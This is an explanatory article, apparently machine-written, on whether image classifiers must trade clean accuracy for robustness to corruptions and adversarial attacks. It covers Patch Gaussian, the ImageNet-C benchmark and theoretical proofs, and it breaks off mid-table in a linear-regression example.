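# Robustness and accuracy in image classifiers: is the trade-off inherent, and does Patch Gaussian escape it?

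## Clean accuracy, robustness and the claim that they conflict

An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. The usual measure of performance is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Pictures in everyday use are often worse than test images. They can be grainy, out of focus or half covered by snow, and sometimes a person has altered them to make the classifier fail. A robust classifier still labels such pictures correctly. Researchers have often found that training for robustness lowers clean accuracy, and they disagree about whether this loss is avoidable.

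*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of the trade-off. Lopes and colleagues trained the same network design in several ways on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, the network labelled 96.2% of clean test images correctly. Adding random noise to the training images lowered this to 94.1%, increasing the number of errors by more than half. Its error score on corrupted images fell from 1.000 to 0.887, but nearly all of that gain came on noisy images. With the noise corruptions left out, the score was 0.995. Lopes and colleagues then proposed Patch Gaussian, which adds the noise only inside a random square of each training image, as a way to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy.

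### Two kinds of robustness

Grain from a cheap camera and an attack by a clever opponent are different tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate them as average case and worst case. Let f be the classifier, and let (x, y) be an image and its true label, drawn at random from the images the classifier is meant to handle. Clean accuracy is the probability

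P[ f(x) = y ].

For corruption robustness, a corruption c such as noise, blur or fog first degrades the image, and nobody picks it with the classifier in mind:

P[ f(c(x)) = y ], averaged over the corruptions c.

For adversarial robustness, an adversary who knows the classifier adds a change δ to each image and picks the most harmful one within a limit ε:

P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

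The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and how much change it allows depends on the norm ‖·‖. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 as a typical ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Each colour value can then change by up to about 8 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice.

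*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines both kinds of robustness using the set of all possible images that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the chance that a randomly corrupted image falls outside this set. Adversarial robustness is the chance that a clean image is farther than ε from the nearest image in the set. Errors can be rare among randomly corrupted images even when there is an error very close to a clean image.

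Papers often use "robustness" without specifying the kind. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues for a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness to attacks. Lopes and colleagues cite this claim, but their experiments concern corruptions. A proof about attacks does not by itself show that training with noise must reduce clean accuracy.

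### Ordinary training, adversarial training and augmentation

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make a loss L(x, y; θ) small. The loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. Ordinary training aims at a low expected loss, the average over images from the distribution:

E[ L(x, y; θ) ].

Tsipras and colleagues write the adversarial counterpart as

E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

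where Δ is the set of changes open to the adversary, usually all those with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Nobody can average over every possible image, so in practice both kinds of training average over the training set. Adversarial training alternates two steps. It searches for the change to each training image that raises the loss most, and then it adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The search starts afresh at every update, which is slow. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, put the extra training time at roughly a factor of ten.

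Data augmentation trains the network on randomly transformed copies of the images, with the labels unchanged. It takes less computation than adversarial training because it does not search for the worst change. The standard recipe for CIFAR-10 pads each 32×32 image by four pixels on each side, crops a random 32×32 piece and mirrors half of the results. Two other augmentations are more relevant to the dispute.

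Cutout fills a random square of a training image with a constant colour. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, designed it to prepare networks for partly hidden objects and make them use the whole picture instead of a few telling details. On CIFAR-10 their square is 16 pixels wide, a quarter of the image's area. Its centre can fall anywhere in the image, so part of the square often hangs over the edge. They found this overhang critical to good results, and they attribute this to the network needing some training images that stay mostly visible. Cutout lowered the clean test error of a Wide ResNet, a common network design, from 3.87% to 3.08%.

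Gaussian augmentation adds an independent, normally distributed random number to every pixel value. Lopes and colleagues draw the noise level σ (the standard deviation) at random between zero and a maximum, add the noise, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. The network that scored 94.1% trained with σ up to 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255. By contrast, Cutout with a 16-pixel square raised clean accuracy to 97.0% in the same comparison but left the corruption score unchanged at 1.002.

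### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Those corruption scores come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark built by Hendrycks and Dietterich. They used code to apply fifteen corruptions from four families to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Family | Corruptions |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
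| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of these corruptions imitate something that happens to real pictures. Shot noise, for example, comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. Each corruption has five severities, from barely visible to destructive, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Where possible, the code varies the corruption from image to image, so the fog pattern differs in each picture. CIFAR-10-C applies the same procedure to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The public release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), contains 10,000 images per severity, or 50,000 per corruption.

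Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the fifteen corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. They worry that a network can get used to one corruption without improving on others, and its score would then overstate its robustness. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Gaussian augmentation goes against this advice because Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen. Hendrycks and colleagues switched to uniform noise for this reason when they tested a version of Patch Gaussian. That overlap is also a reason to give the 0.995 in the opening example more weight than the 0.887.

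### Mean corruption error

The benchmark's summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For one corruption, add up the classifier's error rates E₁ to E₅ at the five severities, and divide by the same sum for a reference model, R₁ to R₅:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅).

The mCE is the average of CE over all the corruptions, and lower is better. Here is the calculation for two corruptions, with invented error rates in per cent:

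| Corruption | Classifier, severities 1–5 | Sum | Reference, severities 1–5 | Sum | CE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 200 | 30, 45, 50, 60, 65 | 250 | 0.80 |
| Fog | 10, 12, 15, 20, 33 | 90 | 8, 10, 12, 18, 27 | 75 | 1.20 |

The mCE is (0.80 + 1.20) / 2 = 1.00, the same as the reference model's. Yet the classifier's average error is lower, at 29.0% against 32.5%. The division gives each corruption equal weight, however hard it is, so an increase in error on an easy corruption can cancel a larger decrease on a hard one.

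An mCE can also fall because the classifier became more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from each error rate before dividing, to measure how much a classifier's error rises when images are corrupted. Their reference is AlexNet, a network from 2012, which scores 100% on both measures. The later ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer errors on corrupted images than AlexNet, but its error rises slightly more between clean and corrupted images.

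Their measurements also show that corruption robustness can improve without lowering clean accuracy. ResNeXt-50, a variant of the same design, had a lower clean error than ResNet-50 (22.9% against 23.9%), a lower mCE (68.2 against 76.7) and a lower relative mCE (88.6 against 105.0). So the dispute over corruptions concerns only particular ways of training for robustness.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable, for three reasons.

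The reference model varies between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors and remark that any baseline would do. Lopes and colleagues divide by the errors of their own plainly trained network, except on the released ImageNet-C files, where they use AlexNet. Hendrycks and colleagues also use AlexNet on ImageNet-C, but on CIFAR-10-C they report average error without dividing. A plainly trained Wide ResNet therefore scores 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C in their paper, while a larger one scores 1.000 in the paper by Lopes and colleagues. Changing the reference model changes how much each corruption counts, which can reverse the ranking of two models.

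The set of corruptions also varies. Lopes and colleagues report one ImageNet-C score on all fifteen corruptions and another on twelve, leaving out frosted-glass blur, motion blur and snow. For the second score, they used the copy of the benchmark from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. A later version of that copy added missing corruptions and fixed the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing.

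The largest known distortion comes from file compression. The public ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also carries faint compression marks. Ford and colleagues took a network trained with Gaussian noise and tested it on the most severe Gaussian corruption. It got 57% of images right when they applied the noise directly in memory, but 10% on the released files, though people can barely tell the two sets apart. Averaged over the five severities, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the released files.

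### Four meanings of "inherent"

People often mean different things when they say that the trade-off is or isn't inherent. The loss of clean accuracy could have any of four causes, and each implies a different remedy.

| Origin of the cost | What would remove it |
| --- | --- |
| The data distribution | Nothing, short of a different task or a weaker adversary |
| A limited class of models | A richer class of models |
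| Finite training data | More training images |
| Current training methods | A better method, with the same data and models |

A single drop, such as from 96.2% to 94.1%, is consistent with any of the four. Distinguishing between them requires a proof, or an experiment that changes the data, the model or the method while holding the rest fixed. The arguments below all concern adversarial robustness.

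One possible explanation for the trade-off is the data distribution. Some patterns, called non-robust features, may predict the label well even though a small change to the image can remove or reverse them. A classifier that relies on them fails under attack, and one that ignores them loses accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues construct a task where this happens even to the Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest possible error. Researchers disagree about whether photographs are like this. Nakkiran (2019) rejects the idea in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, because people appear to recognise images both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use non-robust features that people ignore. In any case, the data distribution looks like a weak explanation for random noise, because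 heavy grain is easy to detect and a flexible enough classifier could in principle use one rule for clean images and another for noisy ones.

Nakkiran proposes that the class of models may be too simple. In his smallest example, the label is +1 or −1, and each of n inputs equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. Taking the sign of the sum of the inputs gives almost perfect accuracy when n is very large, because the sum is then about 0.02n times the label. An adversary who may shift each input by 0.5 can move the sum by 0.5n, which is more than enough to flip its sign. No linear classifier (one that takes the sign of a weighted sum) can get its error rate under this attack below a fixed minimum, however large n is. But a classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and loses no accuracy, so the trade-off in this example comes from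 using only linear classifiers and not from the task itself.

Large neural networks are not obviously too simple, though. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, report an adversarially trained network that labelled every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, both clean and under attack. Its accuracy on clean test images was only 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Since the network could fit the training set both ways but generalized worse to new clean images, the cause seems to be limited data. In the same group's *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. The group suggests that the gap would vanish with unlimited data, but this is an extrapolation, because some gap remains even with all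 of CIFAR-10's training images.

Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to current training methods. They argue that the classes in standard image datasets lie far enough apart for an accurate and robust classifier to exist, and conclude that the trade-off is "not inherent". This overlaps with the finite-data explanation, since a better method may need fewer labelled images. In the 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues changed the method and the data together by adding unlabelled images to adversarial training, and both the clean error and the error under attack fell.

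## Proofs that some tasks force a choice

Extra images helped Raghunathan and colleagues on CIFAR-10, but for some tasks no amount of data would remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed such a task in 2018. Their proof and the later ones below concern adversarial robustness.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, which stand for features of an image. The first one usually matches the label:

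x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p.

The other d features are only weakly related to the label. Each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a small mean, η or −η depending on the class:

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1).

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features still has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when it deviates from its mean by more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label, so a classifier that predicts this sign has a clean accuracy of about 99.9%.

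Suppose an adversary may change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, which is 2η. The adversary subtracts 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The averaging classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. Each change is small compared with the feature's random spread of 1, but the random parts mostly cancel in the average, while the adversary's changes all push the same way. The first feature is safe because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

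The adversary's budget matters a lot. With ε = 0.01, the averaging classifier would still be right 97.7% of the time. However, the adversary needs a smaller budget as the number of weak features grows. With a million of them and η = 0.003, ε = 0.006 is enough to produce the same accuracies as before.

### The theorem

A cleverer classifier than the average might do well on both counts. Tsipras and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 rules this out. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

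pδ / (1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε ≥ 2η.

The proof uses the fact that subtracting 2ηy from the weak features gives them exactly the distribution they have in the other class. For any classifier, define two rates, averaged over the classes:

- u is how often it goes against both x₁ and the weak features when they point to the same class.
- v is how often it sides with x₁ when they point to different classes.

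On clean inputs, the weak features always come from the true class. With probability p, x₁ agrees with them, and the classifier makes an error at rate u. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong, and the classifier makes an error whenever it sides with x₁. So

clean error = pu + (1 − p)v.

Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong class. With probability p, x₁ is right, and the classifier succeeds if it sides with x₁. Otherwise everything points the wrong way, and it succeeds only by going against all of it:

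accuracy under this attack = pv + (1 − p)u.

So siding with x₁ against the weak features counts as an error in the first formula and as a success in the second. When p is at least one half, the second expression is never more than p/(1 − p) times the first, which gives the theorem. For p = 0.95 the factor is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
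| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The classifier that uses only x₁ achieves the accuracies in the last row. Full robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by about five points in this task, and the size of the drop depends on p. With p = 0.99, a classifier could have 99% on both measures.

The adversary in the proof does not need to know the classifier, because the same shift defeats every accurate one. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. The theorem also holds for classifiers of any form, although Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, describe it as a result about linear classifiers.

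### Why more data does not help here

The theorem applies to any function, whether or not it could be learned from examples. With unlimited data, ordinary training can at best find the Bayes classifier, which in this task combines the weak features with x₁ and is right on about 99.95% of clean inputs. By the theorem, its robust accuracy is at most about 1%, so more data would only bring a trained classifier closer to this fragile one.

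Tsipras and colleagues analyse a support vector machine, a standard type of linear classifier, trained on the whole distribution with slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d). Minimising the ordinary loss gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training, which minimises the adversarial loss, makes the classifier robust, but only by putting no weight on the weak features, so its accuracy is p on both measures.

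### Nakkiran's simpler classifiers

In Nakkiran's first example, each of n inputs equals the label with probability 0.51, and a classifier that rounds its inputs is both accurate and robust. Clean inputs take only the values +1 and −1, so rounding restores an attacked value such as 0.5 to its original +1. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task have no gap between their possible clean values, so rounding can't recover the originals.

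Linear classifiers cannot round, and among them the conflict is severe. Consider classifiers that add up k of the inputs and take the sign, with an adversary who may shift each input by 0.5:

| Inputs used (k) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 101 | about 58% | almost 0% |
| 10,001 | about 98% | almost 0% |

Each extra input adds a little information, but it also gives the adversary another 0.5 to work with. For classifiers of this kind, with every weight equal to 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

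(error under attack) + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ is a constant that does not depend on n. As the clean error approaches zero, the error under attack must approach 100%. For linear classifiers with other weights, he proves only that the error under attack cannot fall below a fixed minimum.

Nakkiran's second construction shows that robustness can require much more computation than rounding, which is only a small step up from a linear classifier. The input is a string z of n random bits, plus one extra number that encodes the label in a value of size ε. The label is g(z), where g is a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier reads the label off the extra number and is always right. An adversary with budget ε can erase that number, and then the only way to find the label is to compute g. A classifier that does this is perfectly robust, but it would take too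 long to run for large n.

Nakkiran admits that such a g is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests a milder version in which g is too hard only for neural networks of a certain size. He proves that a trade-off can arise because the class of models is too simple, while Tsipras and colleagues prove that it can arise from the data distribution. Neither proof shows which cause applies to photographs.

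### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a useful way to keep track of the conflict. They write the error under attack as a sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the error on clean inputs. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. The equation holds for every classifier and every distribution because an adversary succeeds either when the classifier was already wrong or when a permitted change moves a correctly labelled input across the boundary. In the worked example above, the averaging classifier has about 0.1% natural error and 99.7% boundary error, while the classifier that uses only x₁ has 5% natural error and 0% boundary error.

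The equation alone does not imply a trade-off, since both terms could be zero. The paper gives an example where they conflict. The input is a single number x, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and its label alternates between positive and negative in stripes of width ε. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and makes no clean errors, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that labels every input positive has a clean error and a robust error of 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

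The same split leads to a training method called TRADES. It minimises

E[ φ(f(x)y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ],

where x′ ranges over the inputs within ε of x. The sign of the score f(x) gives the predicted class, and φ is a smooth penalty that replaces the count of errors. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second term rewards giving x and x′ the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The constant λ sets the balance. In the striped task, a very large λ leads to the Bayes classifier and a very small one to the classifier that always answers "positive".

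### Later lower bounds

Both of these tasks look rather contrived, but the conflict also appears in a more ordinary one. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies classes that each follow a normal distribution. It finds that with two equally common classes and an ℓ2 adversary, the Bayes classifier is also the most robust one. If one class is more common, no classifier is both the most accurate and the most robust, whatever the training method, amount of data or type of model.

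A small case shows why. Let x be a single number with variance 1. Its mean is +1 for the common class, which makes up 90% of the inputs, and −1 for the rare class. The classifier picks a cut-off and assigns everything above it to the common class. An adversary with ε = 0.5 can move each input half a unit towards the other class, as if the means were only +0.5 and −0.5. When the classes overlap more, it pays to favour the common class more strongly, so the best cut-off moves:

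| Cut-off | Clean error | Error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1.10 (best on clean inputs) | 7.0% | 12.2% |
| −2.20 (best under attack) | 8.9% | 9.9% |

CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class, so class imbalance probably isn't what lowers clean accuracy there. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three classes in a row that make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. In this example, a classifier that never predicts the middle class is more robust than the Bayes classifier.

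*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) drops the assumption of normal distributions. It assumes only that the probability of each class changes smoothly with the input, that inputs are spread over the whole space, and that not too many inputs have class probabilities near 50–50. The adversary may move an input by up to r in ℓ2 distance.

The conflict comes from small bumps in the class probabilities. Suppose one class is slightly more likely than the other, except in a narrow interval of width h, where the other class is more likely. A classifier that follows this bump is open to attack on inputs within r of the interval's edges, which adds about r to its error under attack. A classifier that ignores the bump makes some extra errors on clean inputs inside the interval. If the class probability changes at a bounded rate, it stays close to one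 half within a narrow interval, so these errors add only about h². Under attack, it is therefore better to ignore bumps narrower than about √r. For r = 0.01, that is about a tenth of the input range, leaving out constant factors.

Zhang, Peng and Yang use this to work out how much robustness a classifier must give up to keep its clean accuracy near the best possible. In one of their settings, with unlimited data and the worst distribution their assumptions allow, such a classifier's error under attack exceeds the lowest possible clean error by an amount of order r^(1/2). A classifier that may give up some clean accuracy reduces this excess to order r^(3/4). For r = 0.01, the two excesses are 0.10 and 0.03, again without the constants.

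The effect can also be very mild. In the paper's numerical example, the attack radius shrinks with the number of training examples n as r = n^(−1/2). Both excess errors go to zero, and they differ by a factor of order n^(1/24). Even with a million examples, n^(1/24) is only about 1.8.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

Photographs behave like Tsipras and colleagues' task only if an adversary can reverse many of the patterns that predict the label, and the remaining patterns give lower accuracy on their own. The first condition is plausible because small changes easily fool ordinary networks. The second is much harder to establish. Tsipras and colleagues' measurements on real datasets fit their theory, but a loss of clean accuracy could have other causes.

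These tasks also differ from photographs in whether attacks tend to change an input's true class, a distinction Liu (2026) draws in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*. In the striped task, every successful attack on the Bayes classifier moves x to a point where the other label is correct. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, an attacked input is far more likely to belong to the other class than to its original one. But a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat after an attack within the usual budget. The proofs apply to photographs only if the patterns that people ignore carry information that the visible ones lack.

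If two images of different classes in a dataset are within 2ε of each other, an adversary can turn both into the same image halfway between them, and any classifier must get one of them wrong. An existing method combines such conflicts across a dataset into a minimum robust error for every possible classifier. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends this method to cross-entropy, the loss that most networks train on. If no two images of different classes are that close, the minimum error is zero. Yang and colleagues argue that standard image datasets are like this, though a finite dataset might miss overlaps in the full distribution.

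Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, try to estimate those overlaps and conclude that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10, where "certified" means that a proof rules out any successful attack on the image. The best training method they cite reached 62.84%. Their result is weak evidence for a real ceiling. They estimate the distribution by placing a smooth bump around each known image, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the known images cover very little of the space and the estimated overlap depends heavily on the width of the bumps.

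### Random noise in the same tasks

None of these theorems gives a limit for random corruptions. An adversary can defeat the averaging classifier with shifts of 0.06, but the classifier is still right 98.3% of the time when independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to every weak feature, because the noise mostly cancels out in the average. It achieves this without losing any clean accuracy. Nakkiran proves something similar for his first example, where a linear classifier that fails under attack withstands random noise of the same size.

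In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), Zhang and Sun study classifiers that must keep their answer for most random changes within the budget, but may alter it for a small share κ of them. They prove that the highest achievable accuracy is greater under this requirement than when no change may alter the answer, and that it does not fall as κ grows.

Corruptions that change many features together are harder to withstand than independent noise. Suppose a corruption such as fog adds 0.06 to every weak feature, whatever the class. The averaging classifier then labels nearly every input +1 and is right about half the time. Training on foggy examples would not fully solve this, because the weak features of a foggy input from class −1 have the same distribution as those of a clean input from class +1. So even without an adversary, a corruption can force a choice between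 accuracy and robustness if it resembles the difference between two classes.

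## Proofs that both are possible, and what learning both requires

In Tsipras and colleagues' task, small changes can turn a typical input of one class into a typical input of the other. Yang and colleagues prove that when the classes are too far apart for this to happen, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to attack. They argue that standard image datasets meet this condition. Learning such a classifier from a limited number of images is a separate problem and may be harder.

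### Separated classes

A distribution is r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues measured these distances in CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). They used the ℓ∞ norm, where the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value. The table gives the smallest distance between two images of different classes.

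| Dataset | Two training images | A test and a training image | Usual budget ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between two images with different labels is more than three times 2ε (0.062), so no attack within the budget can make them identical. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures leave out a handful of images, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels.

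The proof uses a simple classifier. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class, and picks the class with the smallest distance. Let x be an image of class y. Its distance to class y is 0, and its distance to every other class is at least 2r. Now an adversary moves x to x′, a distance of less than r. By the triangle inequality, each of the distances changes by less than r, so

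dist(x′, class y) < r, and dist(x′, any other class) > 2r − r = r.

Class y is still the nearest after any attack with a budget below r, so the classifier is right on every clean image and every image attacked within that budget. With the CIFAR-10 figures, r is 0.106, and an attack with ε = 0.031 leaves the image within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

Because the distances in this classifier change gradually as the input changes, Yang and colleagues suggest training networks to have class scores that change slowly around each image. They also trained some ordinary networks with access to the test images, to check that such networks can represent an accurate and robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, the network had 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack on those images. The network design can therefore classify these images accurately and robustly, but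 the network may have memorised them.

### What a finite dataset can show

The classifier in the proof needs every possible image of each class. If it has only the training images, the nearest one to a new image may belong to the wrong class, and the guarantee no longer holds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. They reason that very close pairs of images from different classes must at least be rare, since none appear between the training and test sets. They have to assume that the datasets represent the full distribution well to conclude that a robust and accurate classifier exists for it.

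They also use separation to argue that photographs differ from Tsipras and colleagues' task. The weak features in that task follow normal distributions, which have no outer limit, so the classes overlap and the task is not r-separated. The theorem also requires a budget at least twice as large as the shift η in the weak features, whereas the usual budgets for images are much smaller than the measured r.

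This argument is weaker than it looks, because a finite sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest two examples from different classes would be about 4.4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, because random variation makes any two examples differ greatly in at least a few features. That gives r = 2.2, far above the perturbation budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task can have a robust accuracy above 19%.

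Yang and colleagues' own control experiment supports this. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label was still 0.098, which is more than 2ε. On average, the nearest training image with a different label was 0.475 away, almost the same as the 0.479 with the real labels. The smallest distance was larger with the real labels, at 0.220, so the classes make some difference. But much of the measured separation exists because two photographs usually differ a lot in at least one pixel.

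### Separation compared with random noise

The theorem guarantees even less for corruption robustness. On Restricted ImageNet, the smallest distance between training images is 0.180, so r = 0.09. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (standard deviation σ = 0.08) changes about 26% of pixel values by more than 0.09, and one such change puts the image outside the guaranteed radius. Among the roughly 150,000 values in a 224×224 colour image, the largest change is usually around 0.37 before clipping, four times r.

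On CIFAR-10, where r is 0.106, noise with σ = 0.1 also moves more than a quarter of the values too far. Lopes and colleagues used noise up to this level to train the network that had 94.1% clean accuracy.

The measured separation therefore can't show whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust to corruptions. Noise doesn't have to cause errors, though. Random changes rarely all push an input towards another class, which is why the averaging classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' task withstands heavy noise.

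### How far robustness moves the decision boundary

The classes may also overlap, so that even the Bayes classifier makes errors. Morris and colleagues study how far robustness to attack moves the decision boundary in this case. They consider two classes and allow classifiers of any shape, so any region of the input space can be the one that gets the label "class 1". For the Bayes classifier, this is the region A₀ where class 1 is more likely. Let A_ε be a region with the lowest possible error under attacks of size ε. They prove that, within any bounded part of the space, the distance between the two regions is at most

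- C√ε if the boundary of A₀ has corners, and
- Cε if the boundary is smooth,

where C does not depend on ε. The distance here is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. The proof assumes that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other as one moves away from the Bayes boundary, at a rate at least proportional to the distance.

The square root comes from comparing the errors removed and added by a small change to A_ε. Suppose A_ε extends outside A₀, and its farthest point from A₀ is at distance D. Cutting a ball of radius r = D/2 around this point out of A_ε removes more errors than it adds, because the other class is more likely there by a margin of order D. However, an adversary can now also attack class 1 inputs near the edge of the hole. This extends the affected ball from radius r to r + 2ε, which in d dimensions increases its volume by a fraction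 of about 2εd/r. Relative to the ball's volume, the cut therefore removes errors of order D, and the new attacks add errors of order εd/D. If D were much larger than √(εd), the cut would lower the error under attack, but A_ε already has the lowest possible error under attack. So D can be at most of order √(εd). If the boundary is smooth, the ball can have a fixed size however small D is, so the added errors are proportional to ε, and so is the limit on D.

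This is a bound on distance, but the loss of clean accuracy also depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries. That loss can be very small. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where one class makes up 90% of the inputs, a budget of 0.1 moves the best cut-off from −1.10 to −1.22 and raises the clean error only from 7.01% to 7.06%. In high dimensions, though, a thin layer can contain almost all the volume. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, the outermost 1% of the radius holds more than 99.99% of it.

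The constant C also grows with the dimension d, and Morris and colleagues find that it is typically proportional to d for smooth boundaries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so multiplying d by the usual budget of 0.031 gives about 95, while two images can be at most 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Unless the other factors in C are tiny, the bound is uninformative for CIFAR-10 at this budget.

They also prove a version for finite training data, with the same √ε and ε limits. For smooth boundaries, it requires roughly (1/ε)^(2d) examples, enough to have some in every ball of radius ε². With ε = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is already about 10²⁰ examples. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, the number has more than 9,000 digits. Morris and colleagues expect that a better proof could reduce the exponent to about d, but that would still require far more examples than anyone could collect.

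### Correct extra data can increase clean error

Adversarial training can make a network worse on clean images, even though the altered images it adds have correct labels. Raghunathan and colleagues show how this can happen in linear regression, where the model predicts a number and the error is the squared difference between that number and the true one. In their example, the true weights give no error on clean or altered inputs, so the trade-off is not inherent in the data distribution.

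Suppose each input has three features and the true weights are θ* = (1, 0, 1). The only training point is (0, 0, 1), with the correct target 1. Many weights fit this point, and the learner picks those with the smallest Euclidean length, (0, 0, 1). Now add a second training point, (1, 1, 0), also with target 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, so the shortest solution is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The extra point brings the first weight closer to its true value, but it makes the second weight, which was correct, wrong.

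Whether this helps depends on how much each feature varies in new data. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and the first two have mean squares λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10. The expected clean error is λ₁ times the squared error in the first weight plus λ₂ times the squared error in the second:

| Training | Weights | Expected clean error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First point only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1 |
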